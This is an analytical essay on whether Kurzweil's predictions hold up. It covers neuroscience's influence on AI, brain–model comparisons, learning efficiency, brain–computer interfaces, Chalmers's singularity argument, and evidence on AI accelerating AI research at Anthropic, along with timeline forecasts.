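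AI has continued to influence neuroscience in turn, and Botvinick, Wang and colleagues write in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Its Neuroscientific Implications* (2020) that it is now setting new research directions for the field. For example, in 2017 DeepMind researchers improved reward learning by having a program predict the whole range of possible rewards instead of only the average. Three years later, Will Dabney and colleagues found signs that the brains of mice do the same, with some dopamine neurons predicting larger rewards than others.

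### What it did not borrow

Programmers train nearly all of today's networks by working backwards from each error, a method called backpropagation. The psychologist David Rumelhart, with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, popularized it in 1986. They were interested in the mind, but the method is an application of calculus.

A simple case shows why a brain would have difficulty working out how much to adjust each connection. If a signal x passes through two connections in a row, the output is w₁ × w₂ × x. Raising w₁ by a small amount changes the output by that amount times w₂x. The right adjustment to the first connection depends on the strength of the second, which in a brain is a different synapse on a different cell. No one has found a mechanism in the brain that sends this information back accurately. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that small networks can learn even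 if the backward signals pass through fixed random connections, so a brain might manage with a cruder method. Two years later, a team that included Lillicrap tested several biologically plausible methods on a large set of photographs and found that they did much worse than backpropagation.

A Google team working on translation introduced the transformer in 2017. For each word, the network calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares one word's query with the keys of the words around it to get a score for each, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the values. The team called this "attention", but they chose the method largely because it lets GPUs process all the words of a training text at once, whereas earlier networks had to read them in order, as people do.

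Language models get most of their knowledge by predicting the next token in a text. The penalty for each prediction is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of 1 and one quarter gives a penalty of 2. In 1951, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, studied how well people guess the next letter, and speech engineers later used word prediction for decades. After training a model on prediction, companies train it further on people's ratings of its answers and on problems with answers a program can check. This last stage is a form of reward learning, which draws partly on animal psychology.

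A book extract in The Transmitter calls it surprising how much a network can learn by predicting one step at a time, and suggests that brains probably do the same. That may well be true, but it is a guess about the brain based on a success in AI, whereas Kurzweil expected findings about the brain to lead to advances in AI.

### How much credit neuroscience deserves

Demis Hassabis trained as a neuroscientist before he co-founded DeepMind. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) argued that a better understanding of brains could play a vital role in building intelligent machines, although the two fields had begun to work together less. *AI and Neuroscience* (Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick, 2017), a blog post about the article, acknowledged the importance of new statistical methods and faster computers, but said people often overlooked neuroscience's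 contribution. DeepMind's Atari-playing program is a fair example. It stored its past moves and replayed them during training, a method its designers described as biologically inspired.

In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022), Tolias, Tsao, Anthony Zador and about two dozen others made the stronger claim that neuroscience is an essential driver of AI. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to move and act as skilfully as a living one. They reasoned that the abilities all animals share evolved over more than 500 million years, while language is recent.

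Their article appeared a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then, language models have advanced quickly with little help from neuroscience, while robots still struggle with things a squirrel does easily. This weakens the claim that neuroscience is essential to AI progress in general, but leaves open whether neuroscience would help with movement and perception.

Sutton drew the opposite lesson in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he found that researchers made progress for a while by building in what they knew about how people solve the problem. Then general methods of search or learning, using far more computing power, did much better. He thought the contents of minds were too complex to build in by hand, and that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering them.

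An experiment by Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google in 2020 helps explain the disagreement. They used a transformer to recognise images, without most of the structure that vision networks had inherited from Hubel and Wiesel. It did slightly worse than a conventional vision network of similar size when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on 300 million. The brain-inspired structure was an advantage only when data were limited.

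Sutton is therefore right about what produced most of the recent progress, though he does not think language models are the final stage of AI. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he criticised them for imitating people instead of learning from the results of their own actions, and said that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. His view here is close to that of Zador's group.

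Hassabis and colleagues are right that neuroscience gave AI some of its founding ideas. But the ideas were general, and researchers got them from electrode recordings in cats and monkeys and from experiments on animal learning. None of them required the vast amount of brain data on which Kurzweil based his forecast.

### Do trained networks come to resemble brains?

A supporter of Kurzweil could reply that AI has ended up with the brain's methods even though its developers did not set out to copy them. The best evidence comes from studies that use artificial networks to predict brain activity. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that a network trained to recognise objects, but not to imitate neurons, could account for about half of the explainable variation in the responses of neurons high in a monkey's visual system.

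Martin Schrimpf and colleagues did the same for language in 2021, with 43 models. They gave each model the sentences or stories that volunteers had read or heard while researchers recorded their brain activity. They fitted a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers to part of the recordings and used it to predict the rest. The best models accounted for nearly 100 per cent of the explainable variation in two of three datasets. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to be better at predicting brain activity.

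Brain recordings are noisy, so researchers score a model only against the "explainable" part of the signal. They estimate the highest correlation that any model could reach, then divide the model's correlation by it. If the limit is 0.32 and the model reaches 0.30, it scores 94 per cent, even though a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation in the raw signal.

In March 2025, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues published an analysis of brain activity recorded with electrodes from four epilepsy patients in hospital during about 100 hours of everyday conversation. They used Whisper, an OpenAI program that transcribes speech. Its sound-related layers best predicted activity in areas involved in hearing and moving the mouth, and its language-related layers best predicted activity in areas that handle meaning. The areas also became active in the expected order, with language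 areas active before a patient spoke a word and after the hearing areas when the patient listened to one.

Other researchers doubt how much such predictions mean. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues re-examined one of the datasets in Schrimpf's study. Brain activity changes slowly, so two recordings made a few seconds apart are similar whatever the person is reading. If researchers assign recordings at random to the fitting and testing sets, a model can score well just by matching recordings made close together in time. In such a test, a trivial model based only on this closeness in time beat the language models. When the researchers kept neighbouring recordings in the same set, most of what GPT-2 predicted came from sentence length, the word's position in the sentence and the ordinary meanings of individual words, while context and grammar added a little. In 2025 the group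 reported similar problems in all three datasets.

Also in 2025, a team that included Schrimpf tracked language models of eight sizes through training. The models' similarity to the brain's language areas rose together with their grasp of grammar, then levelled off while their knowledge and reasoning kept improving. As the models became better than people at predicting words, further gains in prediction no longer made them more like brains. So the resemblance seems real but limited, and the abilities that matter most for human-level AI developed largely without the models becoming more like the brain.

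Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose a stricter standard. A model must behave like a person or animal, and its internal activity must differ from a brain's by no more than one individual's brain activity differs from another's. Even meeting that standard would not prove a shared mechanism, because two systems can learn similar representations of a sentence by different means. This is probably true of the brain and a transformer trained with backpropagation.

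If the resemblance between artificial networks and the brain is as strong as its supporters think, then researchers arrived at the brain's solutions by giving a general network a difficult task, without scanning anyone's brain. This would support Kurzweil's belief that the brain's methods are good, but it would also mean that engineers didn't need to extract them from the brain.

### What AI can do in 2026, and what it costs to teach

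OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the company began to release in September 2026, shows how far AI has come by the route it actually took. OpenAI reports that the model solves 98 per cent of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test written by professional mathematicians. That same month, it scored 62.7 per cent on the ARC Prize Foundation's test, which uses puzzle games that come without instructions, all of which people can solve. With OpenAI's own software for managing what information the model has available, it scored 99.9 per cent. The model could evidently solve the games, but under standard conditions it had trouble keeping track of what it had learned while playing.

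Judging whether research is good is also harder than solving a set problem. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues reported that AI agents had done all the engineering needed to investigate two unpublished research questions, but the scientists who posed the questions rejected both results.

The largest remaining difference between people and these systems is how much they need in order to learn. A child hears roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, so a 13-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. At three words for every four tokens, that is about 11 trillion words:

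1.1 × 10¹³ ÷ 10⁸ = 110,000 times as many

The gap in energy use is smaller. A brain that runs on 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in twenty years. Meta reports 30.84 million GPU-hours for its largest Llama 3.1 model, on chips that draw up to 700 watts. At that power, the total is about 21,600 megawatt-hours, or roughly 6,000 times as much, not counting cooling or failed experiments.

Neither comparison is entirely fair to the machine. Thousands of people can use copies of a trained model at the same time, whereas each person has to learn from the beginning. Evolution also prepared the brain for learning, at a cost nobody includes. And children take in much more than words. LeCun has calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second:

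16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10⁶ ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

That is more than the roughly 6 × 10¹³ bytes in Llama's training text. But children born blind also learn to speak well, so vision can't be the whole explanation.

Researchers have tried to close the gap. Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has invited teams to train language models on no more than 100 million words. The best entries in the first year did about as well on tests of grammar as models trained on trillions of words, though they had far less knowledge. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by training on easy text before harder text, but this mostly failed. Changes to the network's design helped much more. In the second year, models trained with more computing power generally did better, even with the same amount of text.

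Children's efficient learning is still the strongest case for studying the brain's methods. Language models have made up for inefficient learning because the internet holds so much text, but Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the public supply between 2026 and 2032. A robot in an unfamiliar house has very little data about that house, and a scientist investigating a new disease may have only a few cases. A learning method as efficient as a child's would be extremely valuable in both situations. But nobody has found one, and engineers might invent their own before neuroscientists discover the brain's. The method would not necessarily need spikes, which save energy only under certain conditions and have not yet produced a better language model.

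### How Kurzweil explains the change

Kurzweil has kept the same predicted date throughout. In *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (O'Keefe, 2013), he gave 2029 as the date for a working artificial brain, reasoning that hardware and software were both improving exponentially. At the time, he was promoting a theory of the neocortex based on hidden Markov models.

In the 2024 book, Kurzweil describes AI's history as a contest between two schools. The symbolic school wrote rules, and he argues that it hit a "complexity ceiling". A system of n rules has 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations, any of which might cause an error. Ten rules have 1,023 combinations, and each further rule roughly doubles the number. If one combination in a million causes trouble, adding the twenty-first rule introduces about one new error. He is right that such systems became very hard to extend, but this calculation exaggerates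 the problem, since most rules in a real system never interact, and the medical program MYCIN worked well with hundreds.

The connectionist school built networks that learn from examples. Kurzweil compares its early ideas to Leonardo da Vinci's flying machines, which could not work until lighter and stronger materials were developed. He calculates that computing power per dollar increased about 2.8 billion-fold between Minsky and Papert's book in 1969 and Minsky's death in 2016, doubling every eighteen months. By 2016, networks with a hundred layers were practical.

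This is a good account, and it rightly credits data as well as hardware. But it differs from Kurzweil's 2005 account, in which engineers needed to understand the brain's methods before they could use them. He now counts it as an advantage that neural networks can solve problems "without understanding them". He thinks deep learning is re-creating the powers of the neocortex, so the brain is still part of his account, but now as a way to interpret the machines after people have built them.

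The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* describes Kurzweil as following technological trends the way an artilleryman follows a distant moving target. The comparison suits his work on computing better than his work on the brain. The success of neural networks supports his general claim that cheaper computing would make much more capable machines possible, which is also the main point of Sutton's essay. Their success is also consistent with his predicted date, but it undercuts the claim that scientists would first have to learn how the brain thinks.

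His larger argument doesn't depend on that claim, but it is less certain without it. In 2005 he could say that an accurate enough model of the brain's methods was bound to reach human level, because the brain already had. That reasoning doesn't apply to a network trained on text and rewards, which might fall short of people in some important way however large it gets. Developers can find out only by continuing to build and test it.

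## Would human-level machines lead to a singularity?

Human-level machines would probably speed up the development of better machines, and current AI already seems to be doing this. In November 2026 an outside review found that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. But an intelligence explosion requires each improvement to bring the next one sooner, and nobody has shown that this is happening. Kurzweil's version of the Singularity also requires a way to join brains to machines, and that technology is developing far too slowly to be ready by 2045.

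### Kurzweil's path from 2029 to 2045

Kurzweil leaves sixteen years between human-level AI and the Singularity because he does not expect the first human-level machine to set off an intelligence explosion. In the 2005 book he imagines asking a hundred people from a shopping mall to improve human intelligence. He thinks they would not get far, even with the brain's design and extra speed and memory, and that a machine that has just passed the Turing test would be in much the same position. A large number of machines with the skills of good engineers could improve intelligence, but acquiring those skills would take time.

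Human-level machines would have large advantages over people. Kurzweil estimates that electronic circuits are at least a million times faster than the connections between neurons. Machines can also copy what they learn. Someone who has spent years learning French can't transfer that knowledge directly to a friend, but once one computer has learned to recognise speech, its maker can load the same program onto a million others.

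Kurzweil expects that in the 2030s, nanobots in the brain's capillaries will connect people to computers in the cloud. The biological part of a person's mind would stay the same size while the artificial part grew. If the cloud at first added 1 per cent to a brain's computing power, and that addition doubled every year, it would match the brain after about seven years and have a thousand times the brain's power after about seventeen. At the 1.7-year doubling time that Epoch AI measured for recent chips, it would reach those levels after about eleven and twenty-eight years.

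Good's intelligence explosion doesn't involve any of this, and it could leave people exactly as they are.

### Joining brains to computers

Brain–computer interfaces are still medical devices for people with severe disabilities. Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, makes an implant with 1,024 electrodes that lets paralysed people move a cursor by thinking about the movement. In 2023 a Stanford team turned a paralysed woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, less than half the speed of ordinary conversation. Sending information into the brain is harder. In 2021 researchers reported that 96 electrodes in a blind woman's visual cortex had let her see simple shapes and some letters.

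Going from 1,024 electrodes to one for each of the neocortex's 16 billion neurons would take 24 doublings, or nearly 170 years at the seven-year doubling time that Stevenson and Kording found for neural recording. Kurzweil wants to connect only the upper levels of the neocortex, but even reaching one neuron in a thousand would take almost a century. Optical methods could speed this up, but they usually require a window in the skull.

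A better connection might also make less difference than Kurzweil expects. In 2024 Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimated that people process only about ten bits a second when they type, talk or play a video game, although their eyes take in vastly more. If the brain sets this limit, more electrodes won't remove it. Kurzweil could reply that the cloud would do the extra thinking, but then nearly all the thinking would take place outside the person's brain, and it would be hard to tell a more intelligent person from an ordinary one with a very good AI adviser.

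The computing would also be expensive. Kurzweil's revised estimate for a brain is 10¹⁴ calculations per second. He predicts that minds will be extended at least a millionfold by 2045, which would take 10²⁰ calculations per second for each person. That much 8-bit computing cost about $570 million at late-2025 prices, and would still cost over $30,000 per person at the limit *GATE* estimates for computing hardware. If an intelligence explosion happens before 2045, it will almost certainly be closer to Good's version than to Kurzweil's.

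### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers, who proposed the thought experiment about replacing neurons with chips, also set out Good's reasoning in careful steps. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, calls a machine of at least human-level intelligence AI, and one more intelligent than any person AI+. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues:

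1. There will be AI before long.

2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.

3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers also assumes that no disaster, decision to stop, or other obstacle gets in the way. Someone could therefore accept every step of the argument and still think 2045 is much too early.

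He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers thinks they will probably use an extendible method. *Extensibility argument for greater-than-human intelligence* describes this as a method that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary programming may be an example, since all known software seems improvable. If the method is extendible, the people who used it to reach human level can soon use it to go further.

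The third premise repeats this step. AI+ is better than people at designing machines, so it can design a better machine than people could. That machine can design a better one still, and so on. Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine builds a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself, the twenty-fifth successor is more than ten times as capable as the first machine. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, capability never rises more than about 21 per cent above the first machine's. The argument therefore depends on how quickly the gains shrink, which philosophy alone cannot settle.

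### Which machines could be extended?

Brain emulation may not meet Chalmers's condition. Better scanners and more detailed models would make the copy of a person more accurate, but no more intelligent than the original. In a talk reported by The New Atlantis, Chalmers said that neither biological reproduction nor brain emulation was an extendible method, and he considered simulated evolution the most plausible one. Engineers could try adding neurons to an emulation or adjusting how its synapses learn, but doing this well would require some of the understanding that copying was meant to make unnecessary. Emulations could still help indirectly by running quickly and in large numbers while they look for another method that is extendible.

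Whether a human-level neuromorphic computer would lead to a singularity depends on the program it runs. If it runs a brain emulation, it has the same problem as any other emulation. If it runs a trained spiking network, engineers can extend that network as they would any other, by making it larger and training it longer.

Trained networks owe the least to the brain's structure, yet they best meet the condition in the second premise, as over a decade of steady improvement has shown. A network that only imitated human writing might stop improving around the level of the best writers, but training by trial and error has no such limit where a program can check the result. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became better at Go than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. Nobody knows how far this will work for tasks where success is hard to check, such as choosing a good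 research question.

### A mind that runs 1,000 times faster

The easiest way to improve an emulation is to run it faster. A brain model running 1,000 times faster than a biological brain would experience about 2.7 years in every real day. The BrainScaleS-2 chip already runs at about this speed, but it has only 512 neurons. Based on Zanichelli and colleagues' figures for mouse neurons, a human emulation at that speed would need between 3 × 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Colossus, one of the world's largest AI clusters, has a peak speed within that range, so a single emulation could occupy the whole cluster.

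Such a mind would spend most of its time waiting for the rest of the world.

| Event | Real time | Time for the fast mind |
|---|---|---|
| A person takes a minute to answer a question | 1 minute | 17 hours |
| Human cells in a dish divide once | About 1 day | 2.7 years |
| A factory makes a batch of advanced chips | About 3 months | 250 years |
| A company builds a chip factory | About 3 years | 3,000 years |

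Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much this matters. If thinking takes up a fraction p of a project and everything else takes as long as before, thinking 1,000 times faster speeds up the whole project by

1 / (1 − p + p/1000)

If thinking takes half of a project's time, much faster thinking makes the whole project only twice as fast. The project finishes about ten times as fast if thinking takes 90 per cent of the time, and about ninety times as fast if it takes 99 per cent. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has already run into this limit on a small scale, because AI wrote so much code that human review became the bottleneck.

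Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, considers such limits decisive. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, he says a system can't keep improving itself unless it can also improve its training and hardware and test the results thoroughly in the real world. This is a strong objection to very rapid progress in medicine or chip manufacturing, but a weaker one for AI software, because developers can test a new training method on computers they already own. A fast mind could also choose its experiments more carefully and run many at once. But large training runs take weeks or months, and all the experiments have to share the same chips.

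Speed also doesn't make a mind wiser at first. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, however fast it ran, would ever reach a human insight. A fast human mind would do much better, since people already make discoveries, but it would only speed up discoveries that people could make anyway.

Robin Hanson, the economist who argued that a brain could be copied without being understood, thinks emulations could transform the world without being any smarter than people. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, he imagines an economy run by emulations, most of them copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people. A typical one runs at about 1,000 times human speed. Today a company can build a machine in weeks but has to wait about twenty years for a new adult worker. If companies could copy workers as easily as software, the economy might double every month or so, which would mean growing about 4,000-fold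 in a year. Wages would fall to roughly the cost of the hardware an emulation runs on.

The growth Hanson describes comes from adding workers, so it does not need an extendible method. It does need working emulations, which are unlikely by 2045, and factories that can double the number of computers every month.

### Diminishing returns

The most serious objection to Chalmers's third premise is that research gets harder. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took over eighteen times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), Cunningham and Shetty compare an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it saves a lot of work at first but is little help with the apples at the top of the tree.

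World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a contest between diminishing returns and self-improvement. A simple model shows how it could go either way. Let R be all the research done so far and A the capability of the AI it has produced:

A = Rʳ

Doubling the total research makes the AI four times as capable if r is 2, but only about 1.4 times as capable if r is 0.5. Suppose AI does all the research, at a rate proportional to its own capability. The table shows how long each doubling of capability takes if the first takes a year.

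| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

Self-improvement continues but slows down when r is below 1, and it speeds up when r is above 1. At r = 2, the doublings come so quickly that the formula gives infinite capability after about 41 months, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

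Real machines could not follow that curve to the end. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds that growth towards infinity at a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. He emphasises the generation time, the time one trip around the loop takes. If developers need at least a month to train and test each new model, there can be at most twelve generations a year, however clever the models become. Ord also finds that growth can be faster than exponential without approaching infinity at a fixed date, and such growth could still change the world within a few years.

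The point at which AI self-improvement starts to speed up could come before or after human-level intelligence. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that this point depends on the stability of the whole research system, including how strongly improvements in AI speed up research. A program that is poor at many human tasks might reach it by being very good at AI research, while a human-level machine might not if useful ideas have become too hard to find.

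Cunningham and colleagues (2026) concluded in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Its strength is hard to estimate because AI companies have been adding researchers and computing power at the same time. World Commerce Review notes that the total computing power of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022, which would have brought much of the recent progress even if AI had contributed nothing to research.

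### Is intelligence a single quantity?

Chalmers treats intelligence as something a machine can have more or less of, but a person or machine can be excellent at one kind of thinking and poor at another. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, complained after a talk that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. He thought there was little to analyse without definitions.

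Chalmers's paper does define them, and it also addresses the objection that intelligence is not a single quantity. An explosion needs only one ability that helps to increase itself, such as skill at designing AI systems. Other abilities matter only to the extent that they improve along with it. With this answer the feedback loop is still possible, but the conclusion is weaker, because a machine that became brilliant at designing AI might not become equally good at politics or surgery. Present systems are uneven in this way. They have improved fastest on tasks where a program can check their answers, and much of the evidence that they are speeding up AI research comes from such tasks.

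### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies now use their models to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas. Researchers call the resulting loop recursive self-improvement, though some keep that term for a loop with no people in it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* is a September 2026 paper whose authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It says that better AI acts like a larger research workforce, which then produces still better AI. The paper urges governments to find out how far companies have automated their research, and to develop ways of limiting an intelligence explosion before one begins.

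Anthropic reports that the share of its research work that its Claude models led from start to finish, always under human supervision, rose from almost nothing early in 2026 to about a quarter in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure is not independent. At that stage, the company had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents the results. The main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores, including some from three unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October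 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, though its researchers would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. They attribute roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, so if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20 per cent without AI's help. They are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

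The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests. It falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, which could mean Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes a different argument by which Ord also arrived at about 1.4. One recent model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability, and allowing for that jump makes the later trend less steep.

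METR says the strongest evidence is in the parts of the report that Anthropic removed before publication. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that the details could help others go faster. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that Anthropic was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company in that position benefits from the belief that its products are improving themselves. But METR reached its own conclusions, and several researchers who had expected a much smaller effect changed their minds after reading them.

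Anthropic has since changed its assessment. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress, and in August it judged that it was still below this. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the company's private data, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of mid-July had already met the threshold. On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold by itself, but the next day it told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress rather than on the company's observations of current models.

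There is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but in an explosion the pace would keep rising, from two years of progress in a year to four and then eight. If Anthropic keeps making two years of progress every year, it will be developing faster than before, but at a steady pace. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next twelve months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says there are reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up.

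The staff surveys suggest why progress speeds up much less than daily work. Employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive, on average. People often misjudge such gains, but even if the estimate is taken at face value, progress only doubled. Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that if the Manhattan Project's physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, they would not have built the bomb in half the time.

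People also still direct the research. In October 2026, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that no publicly disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

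Some AI leaders say the singularity has begun. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defines it as the moment when machines start to accelerate their own evolution. They may be right by that definition, but their claim is much weaker than Kurzweil's. Good's loop also seems to be starting earlier than Kurzweil expected, with trained networks on conventional chips and before any machine has passed his Turing test.

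### When forecasters expect human-level AI

Current forecasts differ by more than twenty years, partly because they are about different things. One of the earliest dates comes from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by a research group called the AI Futures Project, which describes how AI might become superintelligent by the end of 2027. The group meant it as a plausible fast path, and its own central estimates were somewhat later. The latest dates come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction).

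| Source | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, scenario | AI far better than the best people at all mental work | End of 2027 |
| OpenAI, target | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Metaculus, weaker question | One system that passes a short Turing test and a few other tests, including a video game | August 2028 |
| Kurzweil | A machine that passes a strict Turing test | 2029 |
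| Metaculus, stronger question | One system that passes a two-hour Turing test, answers expert questions, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |

The Metaculus dates are from July 2026. The last two rows give the median date if such AI arrives this century. The panel's median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree it exists before 2100. Their definition is so demanding that AI could do nearly all office work and most scientific research and still not meet it, if people remained better at a few occupations.

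The Institute ran its survey in April and May 2026, before METR's report on Anthropic. It has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Some people who follow AI research closely have since moved to much earlier dates. Rodriguez reports that Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, sees about a one in three chance that companies will build superintelligence within a year. His estimate assumes that the acceleration will continue, and the public evidence for that is still about a year of results from one company.

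Kurzweil's date of 2029 is towards the early end of this range. It is a reasonable forecast for a machine that passes his Turing test, but an optimistic one for a machine that can do every kind of mental work. None of these forecasts covers people merging with machines, which his singularity also requires by 2045.
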